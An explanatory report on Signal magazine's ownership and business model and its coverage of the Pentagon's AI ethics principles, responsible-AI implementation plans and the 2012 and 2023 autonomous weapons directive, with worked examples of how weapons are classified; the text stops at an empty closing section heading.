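# Signal magazine's coverage of responsible AI, US defense ethics principles and autonomous weapons policy

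## Signal magazine, its publisher and the terms of the debate

Signal is a monthly magazine and news site about military communications, computing and intelligence. Its publisher, AFCEA International (the Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association), is a membership body that brings officers and officials together with the companies that sell to them. In 2012 the US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, issued rules on weapons that can choose their own targets, and it revised them in 2023. In 2020 it adopted five ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI) in general. Signal covers both subjects, which overlap. Many of its readers have to apply these rules or build equipment that meets them, so the magazine is a useful record of how the defense community discusses the subject, although how it earns its money affects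 how its coverage should be read.

### AFCEA and its income

Military and industry leaders founded AFCEA in 1946 to maintain their wartime working relationships in peacetime, according to the association's anniversary article, *Eighty Years of Connection, Innovation and Mission* (2026). It now has more than 30,000 individual members and more than 1,700 corporate members in about 140 chapters (AFCEA, 2026). The individual members include enlisted personnel, officers, civil servants, intelligence staff, academics and company employees. *What is AFCEA?*, a page from the Northern Virginia chapter (AFCEA NOVA), describes the association as a 501(c)(6) nonprofit, the US tax category for business leagues and trade associations.

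AFCEA earns most of its revenue from its own activities. In the year to September 2024 it took in $26.1 million, of which $23.7 million was "program service revenue", the tax form's term for such income. Most of the rest came from investments, and AFCEA reported no contributions or grants. These figures come from the tax filing as reproduced in Siviq's *Armed Forces Communications And*, a profile on a nonprofit-data site. The activities that bring in the program revenue are publications, membership services and about 15 events a year, according to Cause IQ's *Program areas at AFCEA*.

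Events probably matter most to AFCEA's finances. Conferences and meetings cost it $11.4 million that year, close to half of all its spending, and its revenue fell from $18.6 million in 2019 to $13.0 million in 2020, when the pandemic stopped large gatherings. Government and military staff register for the conferences free of charge, while companies buy exhibit space and sponsorships. In its *2026 Media Planner* (2026), AFCEA tells potential advertisers that 44% of the 10,449 participants at WEST 2025, a naval conference in San Diego, came from the military and government. A general who speaks at such a conference is therefore both a news source for Signal and one of the people exhibitors pay to be near.

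None of this shows that AFCEA tells Signal's reporters what to write. If the arrangement affects coverage, it is most likely to affect the choice of subjects and speakers, and much less likely to affect the accuracy of particular facts. Seats on the association's board go to the same community. Siviq lists 101 voting members, more than 20 of them with a retired officer's rank.

### What Signal publishes

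SIGNAL Media's *About SIGNAL* describes an in-house staff of trained journalists who work to "journalistic ethics". It also calls Signal the official publication of AFCEA and says its staff "care deeply about AFCEA". Both descriptions can be true, as is often the case in trade journalism. Combined print and digital circulation averaged 33,500 in fiscal year 2025. In a 2020 reader survey, nearly two-thirds of the audience took part in buying decisions, and 34% of the industry readers had retired from the military or government into similar private-sector work.

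The magazine and its website carry several kinds of item:

- News posts, usually short, which often pass on an official announcement.
- Event coverage, in which a reporter writes up what speakers told an audience, frequently at one of AFCEA's own conferences.
- Longer features in the monthly issue, on themes that AFCEA publishes in advance. The 2026 calendar includes "AI-Driven Warfare", with a blurb about the strategic advantage that AI should bring.
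- Commentary by outside authors, among them AFCEA's younger members in the column "Disruptive by Design" and entrants to a writing contest that the contractor MANTECH sponsors.
- Paid items.

Readers need to take the most care with the paid items, because some closely resemble journalism. For $16,500, a company can buy a "Special Interest Editorial", which SIGNAL Media describes as a two-page feature in the monthly issue. The company chooses the topic, and one of Signal's professional writers interviews its experts and writes the text. For $6,825, a Signal journalist interviews a company's executive on video, and the company also gets a summary article on the Signal website. A sponsored web article of 400 to 600 words costs $1,900. AFCEA sold a similar package for its 80th anniversary, with a one-page article facing the sponsor's advertisement. Signal's writing services cost another $1,500.

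Under SIGNAL Media's *Advertising Terms and Conditions* (2026), sponsored content needs the publisher's approval, and the publisher may reject anything out of keeping with the brand. Approval therefore means that the publisher found a piece suitable for the brand, not that Signal endorses its argument. The website's menu links to a separate page for sponsored content.

So a phrase like "Signal says" can refer to a reporter's finding, a Pentagon official's opinion or an article that a vendor paid to publish. Two items on AI ethics show why it matters which one is meant.

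The earlier piece, *DOD Formally Adopts Five Ethical Principles for AI*, is a news post by Julianne Simpson from the week in February 2020 when the Pentagon announced the principles. Simpson reports the adoption, lists the principles and quotes Dana Deasy, then the department's chief information officer, who said that ethics "remain at the forefront" of its AI work. The post quotes no one from outside the department. It is good evidence of the adoption and of how the Pentagon presented it. Simpson attributes to the Pentagon the claim that the principles will help the military keep its legal and ethical commitments.

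AFCEA's *Making Sure AI Is Ethical* is event coverage, evidently from 2021, of a symposium that AFCEA ran with George Mason University. Its two speakers gave different answers about who is responsible when the military fields an AI system. Thomas Kenney, chief data officer of US Special Operations Command, spread responsibility along a chain of programmers, requirement writers and testers, and called it "the responsibility of all". Melvin Greer, a chief data scientist at Intel, put it on "the person who owns the weapons system". The article reports both answers without comparing them, so each view should be attributed to its speaker rather than to Signal. The reporter also makes some claims directly, such as the opening line that responsible AI "is spreading far and wide" across the Defense Department, a broad claim supported by a short list of recent Pentagon documents.

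A newer article, SIGNAL Media's *AI, Data-Sharing and Avoiding the Next ‘Failure of Imagination’* (2026), apparently from the September 2026 issue, is about intelligence work and covers allied data-sharing and cybersecurity as well as AI. According to its summary, experts discuss both the benefits and the "new risks".

That is a small sample from an eighty-year-old magazine. Signal comes free with AFCEA membership, and SIGNAL Media's *Learn More About Sponsors* lists a subscription for everyone else, so part of its output isn't on the open web. Signal may have run a story on the weapons directive, for example, even if a search doesn't find one.

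### The 2012 directive

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, on November 21, 2012. A Pentagon advisory board had urged more aggressive use of autonomy that summer, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The directive set policy for autonomous functions in weapons and aimed to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that operators did not mean to hit. It required realistic testing, controls that trained operators could readily understand, and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons outside certain exempt categories needed approval from two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development and again before fielding.

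### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and supervised weapons

The directive's glossary sorts weapons by one question: who selects the target?

An **autonomous weapon system** is one that can "select and engage targets" without further human input once someone has switched it on. The Israeli Harpy drone is a standard example. It circles over an area for up to nine hours, waits for radar emissions that match its library of enemy radars, then homes in on the source and attacks it. A person decides whether to launch the drone and where to send it, but no one chooses which radar it attacks. This description comes from *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

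A **semi-autonomous weapon system** is meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. With the Javelin anti-tank missile, for example, the gunner locks on to a tank and fires, and the missile then steers itself. A semi-autonomous weapon may also find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank those the operator has selected and time the shot, provided that a person decides what to engage. Some homing munitions count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view when it switches on.

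An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** is a kind of autonomous weapon, not a halfway category, because it selects and engages targets by itself. Its design lets a person stop it before it does unacceptable damage. The Phalanx gun on US warships works this way in automatic mode, when it detects and shoots at incoming missiles. The 2012 text called such weapons "human-supervised". The new name fits a wider edit in the 2023 revision, which replaced "human operator" with "operator" in the definitions, as *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* notes.

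Under the 2012 rules, a weapon's category helped determine whether it needed the senior officials' approval. Semi-autonomous weapons were exempt. Supervised weapons were also exempt if they defended manned bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and did not select people as targets, as were autonomous weapons that used non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some jamming, against equipment. The Harpy fits none of these exemptions, so a US equivalent would have needed approval at both stages.

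These definitions do not mention AI. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) treats autonomy as a capability that AI enables, though people often use the two words interchangeably. Ordinary software can also make a weapon autonomous, as it does the Harpy. Much military AI has nothing to do with firing weapons, so a Signal article about AI ethics may have little bearing on Directive 3000.09.

### Four phrases for the human role

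People debating autonomous weapons use four similar-sounding phrases that differ in what a person has to do and when.

| Phrase | What the person must do | When | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve the engagement | Before every engagement | Common in debate, absent from the directive |
| Human on the loop | Watch the weapon and stop it if necessary | While it operates | Close to the directive's supervised category |
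| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Exercise judgment over the use of force | No fixed moment | The directive's standard, without a definition of "appropriate" |
| Meaningful human control | Keep real control over individual attacks | In each attack | A proposal for international law |

Senior officers have confused the first phrase with the third. Allen's CSIS commentary quotes Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defenses against drones, saying in 2021 that policy required a human "within the decision cycle" to authorize an engagement. "He is simply wrong," Allen writes. The directive allowed some of the defensive systems that Pelini thought it ruled out, and exempted them from senior approval. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, made a similar claim about lethal force that year. Carter, who had signed the directive, later told an audience as defense secretary that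 the public "will insist on a human being involved" when the military uses force. *The Need for a Human in the Loop*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported the remark under a headline that turned it into the stricter phrase. Carter was predicting public opinion, which is different from stating a rule that a person must approve every shot, and quotations in the defense press can easily obscure that difference.

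A different weakness of "on the loop" supervision is that a person may have the power to stop a weapon but too little time or information to use that power. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report, argues that such oversight turns into "rubber-stamping" in realistic conditions, because machines act faster than people can think and operators tend to trust automated advice. The argument is plausible for a missile defense that has seconds to react, but weaker for a slow weapon over an empty stretch of sea, where the operator may have minutes.

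Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the directive's revision at the Pentagon, would drop the word "loop" altogether. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) objects that it implies continuous oversight in battle, which even existing conventional weapons do not have. He focuses instead on the accountable person who authorizes force before anyone deploys the weapon. Armies already use long-range missiles this way, since nobody supervises them in flight. But this approach relies heavily on a decision that someone may make hours before the weapon finds a target. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph from the US Army War College Press, agrees that policy should stop fixating on what an operator can do after activation, but wants the department to spell out what appropriate judgment means throughout the engagement. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023)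 also finds the standard ambiguous in both the original directive and the revision.

"Meaningful human control" entered the debate through Article 36, a British campaign group that began in 2013 to press for a legal requirement of such control over individual attacks. Several states took an interest. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude operators who press "approve" without understanding what the machine has found, but it is still vague because how much understanding is enough remains unsettled.

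The Harpy shows how the standards can differ. Nobody approves its attack once it is on patrol, so there is no human in the loop. A commander who knew the area, the enemy's radars and the drone's limits could still claim to have exercised appropriate judgment in launching it. A campaigner for meaningful human control could answer that nobody controlled the individual attack, because nobody knew which radar the drone would strike or when.

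## 2018 to 2023: the ethical principles and the plan to carry them out

In 2018 the Pentagon's leaders asked the Defense Innovation Board, an outside advisory committee, to propose ethical principles for military AI. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, chaired the Board. The work took 15 months, according to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*. The Board held two public listening sessions at universities and three roundtables, whose participants included AI researchers, retired four-star generals, human rights lawyers and arms control activists. It received almost 200 pages of public comments. It also ran a tabletop exercise and a classified "red team" session to test the draft principles in realistic scenarios.

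In October 2019 the Board, which could only advise, voted to send the defense secretary five principles and twelve recommendations for putting them into practice. The principles were not meant to "restrict the Department's capabilities", and none of them prohibits a particular use of AI.

### What the principles require

An invented example can illustrate the five principles. A tool scans drone video and labels the vehicles it finds so that analysts can pick out military ones. Fox 5 New York's *DOD adopts 'ethical principles' for Artificial Intelligence* mentions a similar example, systems that search aerial imagery for targets.

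Under the "responsible" principle, people are accountable for what an AI system does, because software has no legal or moral standing of its own. In a longer supporting document, the Defense Innovation Board describes layers of responsibility. The first layer falls on the people who specify, design, buy and test a system, and the next on the commanders and operators who use it in combat. After the fighting, the military justice system can hold individuals accountable, and the United States is responsible as a state for breaches of international law. Commanders can meet their responsibility only if they have the training and information to know how the system behaves. The Board took the phrase "appropriate levels" of judgment from Directive 3000.09, the weapons policy, and extended it to all military AI, including software for health care and logistics, but neither document defines "appropriate".

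The "equitable" principle is about bias. The Board avoided the word "fair" because the Pentagon wants an unfair advantage over the enemy in a fight. It expected this principle to matter more outside combat, such as in software that uses old personnel records to recommend promotions. It also thought some bias was useful, since targeting software should be better at finding enemy combatants and sparing civilians. The builder of the vehicle tool therefore has to look for unintended errors, such as mistaking one region's farm trucks for rocket launchers.

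"Traceable" mostly means keeping records. The Board suggested "datasheets" describing where training data came from, how people collected and labeled it, and which uses it suits. Once a tool is in service, its managers would log who uses it and why, which would help them catch uses its builders didn't plan for.

To be "reliable", the tool needs a clearly stated purpose and testing within that purpose for as long as it stays in service. The Board said that conventional tests are not enough for software that keeps learning, and that adequate testing of several AI systems working together "may in fact be impossible". It wanted the level of assurance to rise with the stakes, and accepted that a system might need none if it puts no one's life, well-being or property at risk.

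The "governable" principle requires engineers to plan for failure. The vehicle tool should detect conditions it was not built for, and people need a way to stop it. The Board considered whether the Pentagon should be able to disable any AI system completely, but chose looser wording. The military already uses some weapons that it cannot switch off or recall after a certain point, and the Board worried that a stricter standard for AI would restrict the department too much.

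### What changed before adoption

Mark Esper, then defense secretary, adopted the principles on February 21, 2020, and officials announced them three days later. The official text, in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, keeps the Board's names for the five principles but changes the wording of each one.

| Principle | The Board's wording, 2019 | The adopted wording, 2020 |
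|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings should exercise appropriate levels of judgment"; they answer for "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" | "DoD personnel will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care"; they answer for "development, deployment, and use" |
| Equitable | "avoid unintended bias" that would "inadvertently cause harm to persons" | "minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities" |
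| Traceable | "technical experts" understand the system | "relevant personnel" understand the system |
| Reliable | testing of "safety, security, and robustness" within a "domain of use" | testing of "safety, security, and effectiveness" within "defined uses" |
| Governable | avoid "unintended harm or disruption"; "human or automated" shutdown after "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | avoid "unintended consequences"; ability to shut down after "unintended behavior" |

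Some of the edits made the text firmer. The department changed "should" to "will" throughout, added "care" to "judgment", and used the term "relevant personnel", which can include a commander as well as an engineer. In the principle on bias, "minimize" is a weaker requirement than "avoid", but the department also removed the reference to harm, so the principle covers every unintended bias.

The most significant deletion is the word "outcomes". The announcement gives no reason for it. One defensible reason is that a commander can decide carefully on good information and still get a terrible result, and under the law of war, decisions are judged by what people knew at the time. That law still applies, so the deletion relieved no one of a legal duty, but it removed the plainest statement that someone is responsible for the result as well as the process.

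The other two terms lost, "robustness" and "escalatory", are more technical. Robustness is a system's ability to cope with unfamiliar or hostile inputs, and a tool that is effective in tests may still have little of it. "Escalatory" reflected the Board's concern that opposing AI systems might react to each other faster than leaders could find a way out of a crisis. The Board had pointed to automatic trading halts on stock exchanges as a possible model. The adopted text covers such behavior only under the general term "unintended", and no longer specifies whether a person or a machine should shut the system down.

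### How Signal reported the adoption

Simpson's news post in Signal does not compare the two versions. Much of it is the Pentagon's press release with light edits. The opening is almost the same, the sentence on "combat and non-combat functions" is identical except for the added words "according to the Pentagon", and the list of principles differs only trivially. The quotation from Dana Deasy, the chief information officer, also comes from the release. Simpson mentions the live event where Deasy and Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), announced the principles, but quotes nothing from it that is not in the release.

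The post leaves out a few useful details. The release named the JAIC to coordinate implementation and quoted Esper on the need to "accelerate the adoption of AI". The Associated Press report that Fortune ran as *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) mentions that acceleration in its first sentence. Navy Times (2020) reported Shanahan's argument that the principles set the United States and its allies apart from their adversaries. Even the Pentagon's own news story, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, includes more from the briefing than Signal does, such as Shanahan's belief that the first nation to master AI will prevail on future battlefields. Signal's post is still a handy reference because it prints all five principles in full.

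### Who answers for a mislabeled vehicle

Signal's other early article on the subject, *Making Sure AI Is Ethical*, is undated. The reporter mentions the Pentagon's "responsible AI memo" of May 26, 2021, and a "newly approved" strategy for JADC2, the plan to connect the armed services' sensors and command systems. The article is from late May 2021 at the earliest, and probably not much later.

At the symposium AFCEA reported on, Thomas Kenney of Special Operations Command compared AI with ordinary software, where a "chain of custody" includes everyone who handles the code. Melvin Greer of Intel cited the Pentagon's data strategy, which treats data as a weapon system, and reasoned that whoever owns the weapon must therefore judge whether it works properly in the field.

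Suppose the developers of the vehicle tool gathered nearly all their training images in deserts. A unit then uses the tool over snowy farmland, and the tool labels a truck full of irrigation pipes as a rocket launcher. An analyst accepts the label, and a commander orders a strike that kills the driver.

Kenney's chain is useful for finding out what went wrong. The programmers relied on narrow data, the people who wrote the requirements never mentioned snow, and the testers worked only in the desert. Each of them could fix something before the next mission. But if everyone is responsible, each can also blame the others, and the driver's family may find that no one in particular has to answer for what happened.

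Greer's rule appears to give them someone to hold responsible, but it isn't obvious who the owner is when one office buys the software, another runs it and several units act on its labels. If the owner is the commander, the rule may also be unfair to someone who may never have heard about the missing images. Greer's answer suits suppliers because it puts the burden on the customer, though nothing in the article suggests that this was the motive. The government also protects some contractors from liability for harm to third parties, which the Board had thought could encourage them to take more risks.

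The Board's layers fit the case better than either answer alone. The commander is responsible for the strike, but only to the extent that people earlier in the chain passed on what they knew about the tool's limits. The article does not mention the layers, although the Board had published them more than a year earlier.

The speakers also differed on trust. Greer wanted commanders to be able to use AI "without any kind of hesitation", though some hesitation might have saved the driver in the invented case. Kenney was more cautious and compared the process to training an Army private, who doesn't get a heavy weapon and all its ammunition on the first day.

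### The 2021 memorandum and the 2022 Pathway

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the memorandum that the symposium was discussing. In it, the Department of Defense (2021) reaffirmed the five principles and applied them to AI "of any scale", for business as well as war. It then organized the work of carrying them out under six tenets:

- Governance: oversight and accountability, both across the department and within each of its parts.
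- Warfighter trust: training for users, and testing that draws on live monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and user feedback.
- Product and acquisition lifecycle: tools and guidance for managing risk from design through purchase and use.
- Requirements validation: responsible AI as part of the formal statements of what new equipment must do.
- Ecosystem: cooperation with allies, universities and industry.
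- Workforce: recruiting, training and keeping people who understand the subject.

The JAIC was to lead the work through a working council of colonels, Navy captains and civilians of similar rank. The Board had recommended a more senior committee that would report directly to the deputy secretary. Hicks gave the council 150 days, until late October 2021, to finish a detailed plan.

Hicks signed the finished plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, in June 2022, about eight months after that date. DefenseScoop covered it in *Pentagon unveils long-awaited plan for implementing ‘responsible AI’*. By then the JAIC had become part of the new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which took over the work. The 47-page Pathway divides the six tenets into 64 "lines of effort", or assigned tasks, with responsible offices and estimated timelines.

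Under one task, the CDAO and other offices had to decide whether the Pentagon needed a new procedure to check warfighting AI against the principles. Gregory Allen of CSIS, formerly the JAIC's director of strategy and policy, argued against a separate review. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon reaches important waypoint in long journey toward adopting ‘responsible AI’*, he said the department should build responsible AI "into — not on top of" its existing legal and safety reviews. That would mean less paperwork for program offices. But a legal review of the vehicle tool could find the weapon it serves lawful without anyone asking where the training images came from.

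A second task in the plan was to change how the military writes requirements, through a memorandum from the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the body of senior officers that approves requirements for equipment the services will share. Requirements are written early enough to affect testing. If the requirement for the vehicle tool lists snow and farmland, the testers have to test it in both.

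In the plan, the department also committed to addressing AI ethics when it updated Directive 3000.09. The 2023 revision required AI in weapons to follow the principles.

Allen thought the tasks on warfighter trust were "big" because the Pentagon generally lacked mature procedures for proving that an AI system was fit for critical uses. Without investment in testing, he thought, promising systems would wait in a queue. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thought the plan's shared repository of model AI projects would work poorly because the department keeps its data in separate compartments and restricts access to open software.

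### The toolkit

The CDAO released its Responsible AI Toolkit to Pentagon employees in September 2023 and put an interactive version online for the public on November 14, as MeriTalk reported. Use by project teams was voluntary. The toolkit consists of questions, templates and a list of more than 70 software tools, most of them free and already common in industry. The CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* calls this first release a "Minimum Viable Product", software developers' term for an early version that does just enough to be useful.

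A team works through six stages, which the CDAO abbreviates as SHIELD. The team sets the project's foundations, turns general aims into specific ones ("hone operationalizations"), improves the design, evaluates the result, logs what it did and monitors the system in use. It also writes "statements of concern", short factual descriptions of what might go wrong. For the vehicle tool, one might be that the training data includes few trucks in snow. The team then plans how to reduce the risk and revisits the statement as the project develops. A companion guide, the Defense AI Guide on Risk, helps teams identify such problems.

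The toolkit also sorts people into those who are responsible, accountable, supporting, consulted or informed on each question. This partly settles the disagreement between Kenney and Greer, because a team can spread the work along a chain of people and still record who is accountable for each part.

The CDAO planned to add standard contract language and a guide to testing how people and AI work together. The contract language could have been the most useful addition, since a voluntary exercise inside the Pentagon does not bind suppliers. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that the Pentagon moved the CDAO under its research and engineering chief in 2025.

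Searches of the open web turn up no Signal report on either the Pathway or the toolkit, although the magazine's subscriber-only pages may contain one. Other trade outlets covered both. If Signal covered neither, that is a more serious omission than its thin post on the principles, because many of its readers would have had to use these documents.

### Principles without pass marks

Critics complained from the start that nobody could tell whether a system met the principles. The day after the announcement, The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) called them "hazy" and pointed out that "appropriate levels of judgment and care" could mean many things.

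Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made a more constructive version of the complaint. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, which CSET wrote after the Pathway came out, welcomes the plan's clear direction but finds that the principles are "not quite sufficient" to guide development, buying and operations. CSET proposed that the Pentagon borrow definitions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Pentagon would keep "responsible" and "traceable" as terms particular to the military, but move "governable" toward NIST's "safe" and "equitable" toward "managing bias". It would also adopt several new terms, including "robustness", which it had cut from the Board's draft.

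Shared definitions would help contractors, who could then use the same terms with civilian and military customers, but definitions alone would not set a minimum standard to meet.

The Pentagon replied that the measuring has to happen project by project. *DAGR SHIELD and the DoD RAI Toolkit*, a CDAO slide presentation, describes responsible AI as turning principles into "metrics, and benchmarks to fit the use case at hand". The Pathway names trust as its goal, but Jane Pinelis, then CDAO's chief of AI assurance, told the news site FedScoop that specialists in the field try to avoid the word, which has hundreds of mostly qualitative definitions. They prefer "justified confidence", meaning confidence that rests on test evidence. The difference is important because soldiers can also come to rely on a tool that works badly.

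The Pentagon is right that one number could not suit both a targeting tool and a program that schedules truck repairs, but its answer leaves a lot to each project team. CDAO's undated web page *Responsible AI* claims that the department fields no AI that conflicts with the principles, which outsiders have little means of checking. For the vehicle tool, a sensible benchmark would be the share of civilian trucks that it labels as military, measured separately for each kind of terrain. The toolkit can help a team choose that measure and record the results. But the principles set no error rate above which the tool must not be used, and a team under pressure to deliver could skip the toolkit.

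## January 2023: the revised weapons directive and the dispute over human judgment

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy, is binding, unlike the Responsible AI Toolkit, which a project team could skip. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks approved a revised version of the directive that took effect on January 25, 2023. The Pentagon must reissue, update or cancel a directive after ten years, and the previous text dated from 2012.

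### How the directive sorts weapons

The Department of Defense directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator steers by laser or wire. For all other weapons, the category still depends on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

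The 2012 text did not define "specific target group", so the boundary was hard to find. Under the 2023 definition, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as one, but a model of tank does not. Paul Scharre, in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), calls this the most significant clarification in the revision. He led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 directive and now works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

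Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review, the extra approval by top officials:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles and ships, against sudden or massed attacks. They may target only "materiel", meaning equipment.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by targeting only equipment.
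- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review, trained operators and a design that allows appropriate levels of human judgment.

All other autonomous weapons need two rounds of approval, one before formal development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

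At the development stage, these officials must verify that commanders and operators will be able to exercise appropriate judgment when they use the weapon as planned. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intends, or else break off or get further input from an operator. The officials also check that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets and guards against failure and tampering, and that the test plans are realistic. Lawyers must have finished a preliminary review.

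Before fielding, the officials need results as well as plans. The weapon must have been tested in realistic conditions, including against things an enemy might do to it, and its engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Operators need adequate training and controls they can easily understand. Someone must watch for later changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail. The weapon also needs a full legal review, and at both stages any AI in it must be consistent with the ethical principles and the 2022 Pathway.

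None of these checks has a numerical pass mark, but the directive makes the research under secretary responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Scharre expects this to help settle how safe an autonomous weapon has to be.

In cases of urgent military need, the vice chairman or any one of the three under secretaries may ask the deputy secretary to waive the review.

### What changed from 2012

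Scharre's clause-by-clause notes and the Department of Defense's 2012 text bring out these main differences:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific target group | No definition | A particular group of targets, not a type |
| Supervised defense of crewed sites and vehicles | Exempt if the weapon is at the site or on the vehicle | Also exempt if the weapon is elsewhere on a network |
| Supervised defense of uncrewed vehicles | Needs senior approval | Exempt |
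| Modified weapons | No explicit rule | New review if the changes take the weapon outside its earlier approval |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that the weapon works as expected | To "provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not pick new targets | No equivalent sentence |
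| Waiver | The approving officials request it together; the legal review stays | Any one of four officials may request it; no stated exception for the legal review |
| AI | No mention | Must be consistent with the principles and the Pathway |

Two of these changes are less alarming than they look. A drone that picked new targets after losing its radio link would have an autonomous mode, so under the 2023 rules it would need senior approval unless another exemption applied. The waiver does not apply to the separate paragraph that requires the military services to carry out legal reviews of all these weapons.

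The softer wording on testing is a substantive change, though perhaps a more realistic one, since no test program can ensure that a weapon never fails. A new sentence in the glossary explains that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", but does not specify what level is acceptable.

The revision also made the review easier to find and use by adding a flow chart, naming the office that receives requests, and setting up an Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group. The group's members come from the policy, acquisition, research, testing, legal and AI offices and the Joint Staff. It advises on whether a weapon needs review and helps prepare the case, but it can't approve anything. Acquisition rules must now require each program to document why its weapon is exempt. Previously, Scharre notes, a weapon could go through the acquisition process without anyone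 having to consider whether the directive applied.

### What falls outside it

In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, explained why it excludes cyber systems. He said other policies already govern them and the department saw no need to add another requirement.

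Horowitz also told reporters that the directive "does not, does not, cover S&T", meaning science and technology work such as laboratory research and early prototypes. The text is less categorical, since it does not list research among its exclusions and it applies to the "design" and "testing" of weapons. But senior review starts only at formal development, which for major programs is a decision point called Milestone B. According to Breaking Defense, even the most advanced programs were still experimental in early 2023, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that fly alongside crewed jets. Engineers can therefore find out what works before they make a case for approval, but the officials may first see a weapon after its supporters have spent years on it.

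The directive binds only the Defense Department. Human Rights Watch points out that it does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones, or the police and border agencies.

### Three weapons under the rules

Suppose a pilot selects an enemy warship and launches a homing missile, which flies toward the ship, switches on its seeker and steers itself to the target. The missile is semi-autonomous because the pilot selected the ship, and it needs no senior review if it has no autonomous mode. If it locks on only after launch, it counts as semi-autonomous only if the crew also follows procedures that maximize the chance that no other ship is in the seeker's view. In a crowded shipping lane, the classification therefore depends on the crew's tactics as well as the missile's software.

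Horowitz has since described a harder case, an air-to-air missile that uses computer vision to find its target after launch and that nobody can call back. He says the human judgment lies in the commander's decision to authorize force and the operator's decision to fire. That may satisfy the standard, but the missile's classification depends on whether the operator selected the target. It is semi-autonomous if the operator chose a particular flight of aircraft. If it may attack any enemy bomber it recognizes, it is autonomous and needs senior approval.

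A sailor normally controls the Phalanx, a ship-defense gun, directly and turns on its automatic mode when there are too many incoming missiles for a person to track. Navy crews have used this mode against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. The gun is autonomous in this mode but still exempt from senior approval, because an operator supervises it, it fires at equipment, and it protects a crewed ship from a sudden or massed attack. The 2012 rules would have required senior approval to put the same gun on an uncrewed vessel, but the 2023 rules do not. A version that selected swimmers as targets would need approval under both sets of rules.

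Suppose a unit launches a loitering munition, an armed drone that can recognize one model of rocket launcher. The commander gives it a ten-kilometer square and one hour, and it attacks any launcher of that model it finds. A model is not a specific target group, so the drone is autonomous. It uses lethal force and isn't defending anything, so no exemption applies and it needs both rounds of approval. The officials would have to ask whether it could mistake a truck full of irrigation pipes for a launcher, because the design must account for risks to non-targets. They could not approve a version that roamed without limits of time or place.

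Gregory Allen warned in his 2022 CSIS commentary that if every retraining of such a drone's recognition software led to another senior review, a formidable barrier could become an insurmountable one. The 2023 rule mostly solves this problem. The original approval would probably cover retraining on new images of the same launcher in snow, but probably not adding a second kind of vehicle to the target list.

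The drone would be semi-autonomous if it attacked only a particular column of launchers that an operator had already selected. Real weapons can be hard to classify. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields. Operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could keep flying after losing their radio link and could identify and prioritize targets by themselves. Under the Pentagon's definitions, the aircraft parked at one airfield would probably count as a specific target group, and software is allowed to rank targets within it. A drone that could go on to attack aircraft no operator had selected would be autonomous.

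### Were the changes minor?

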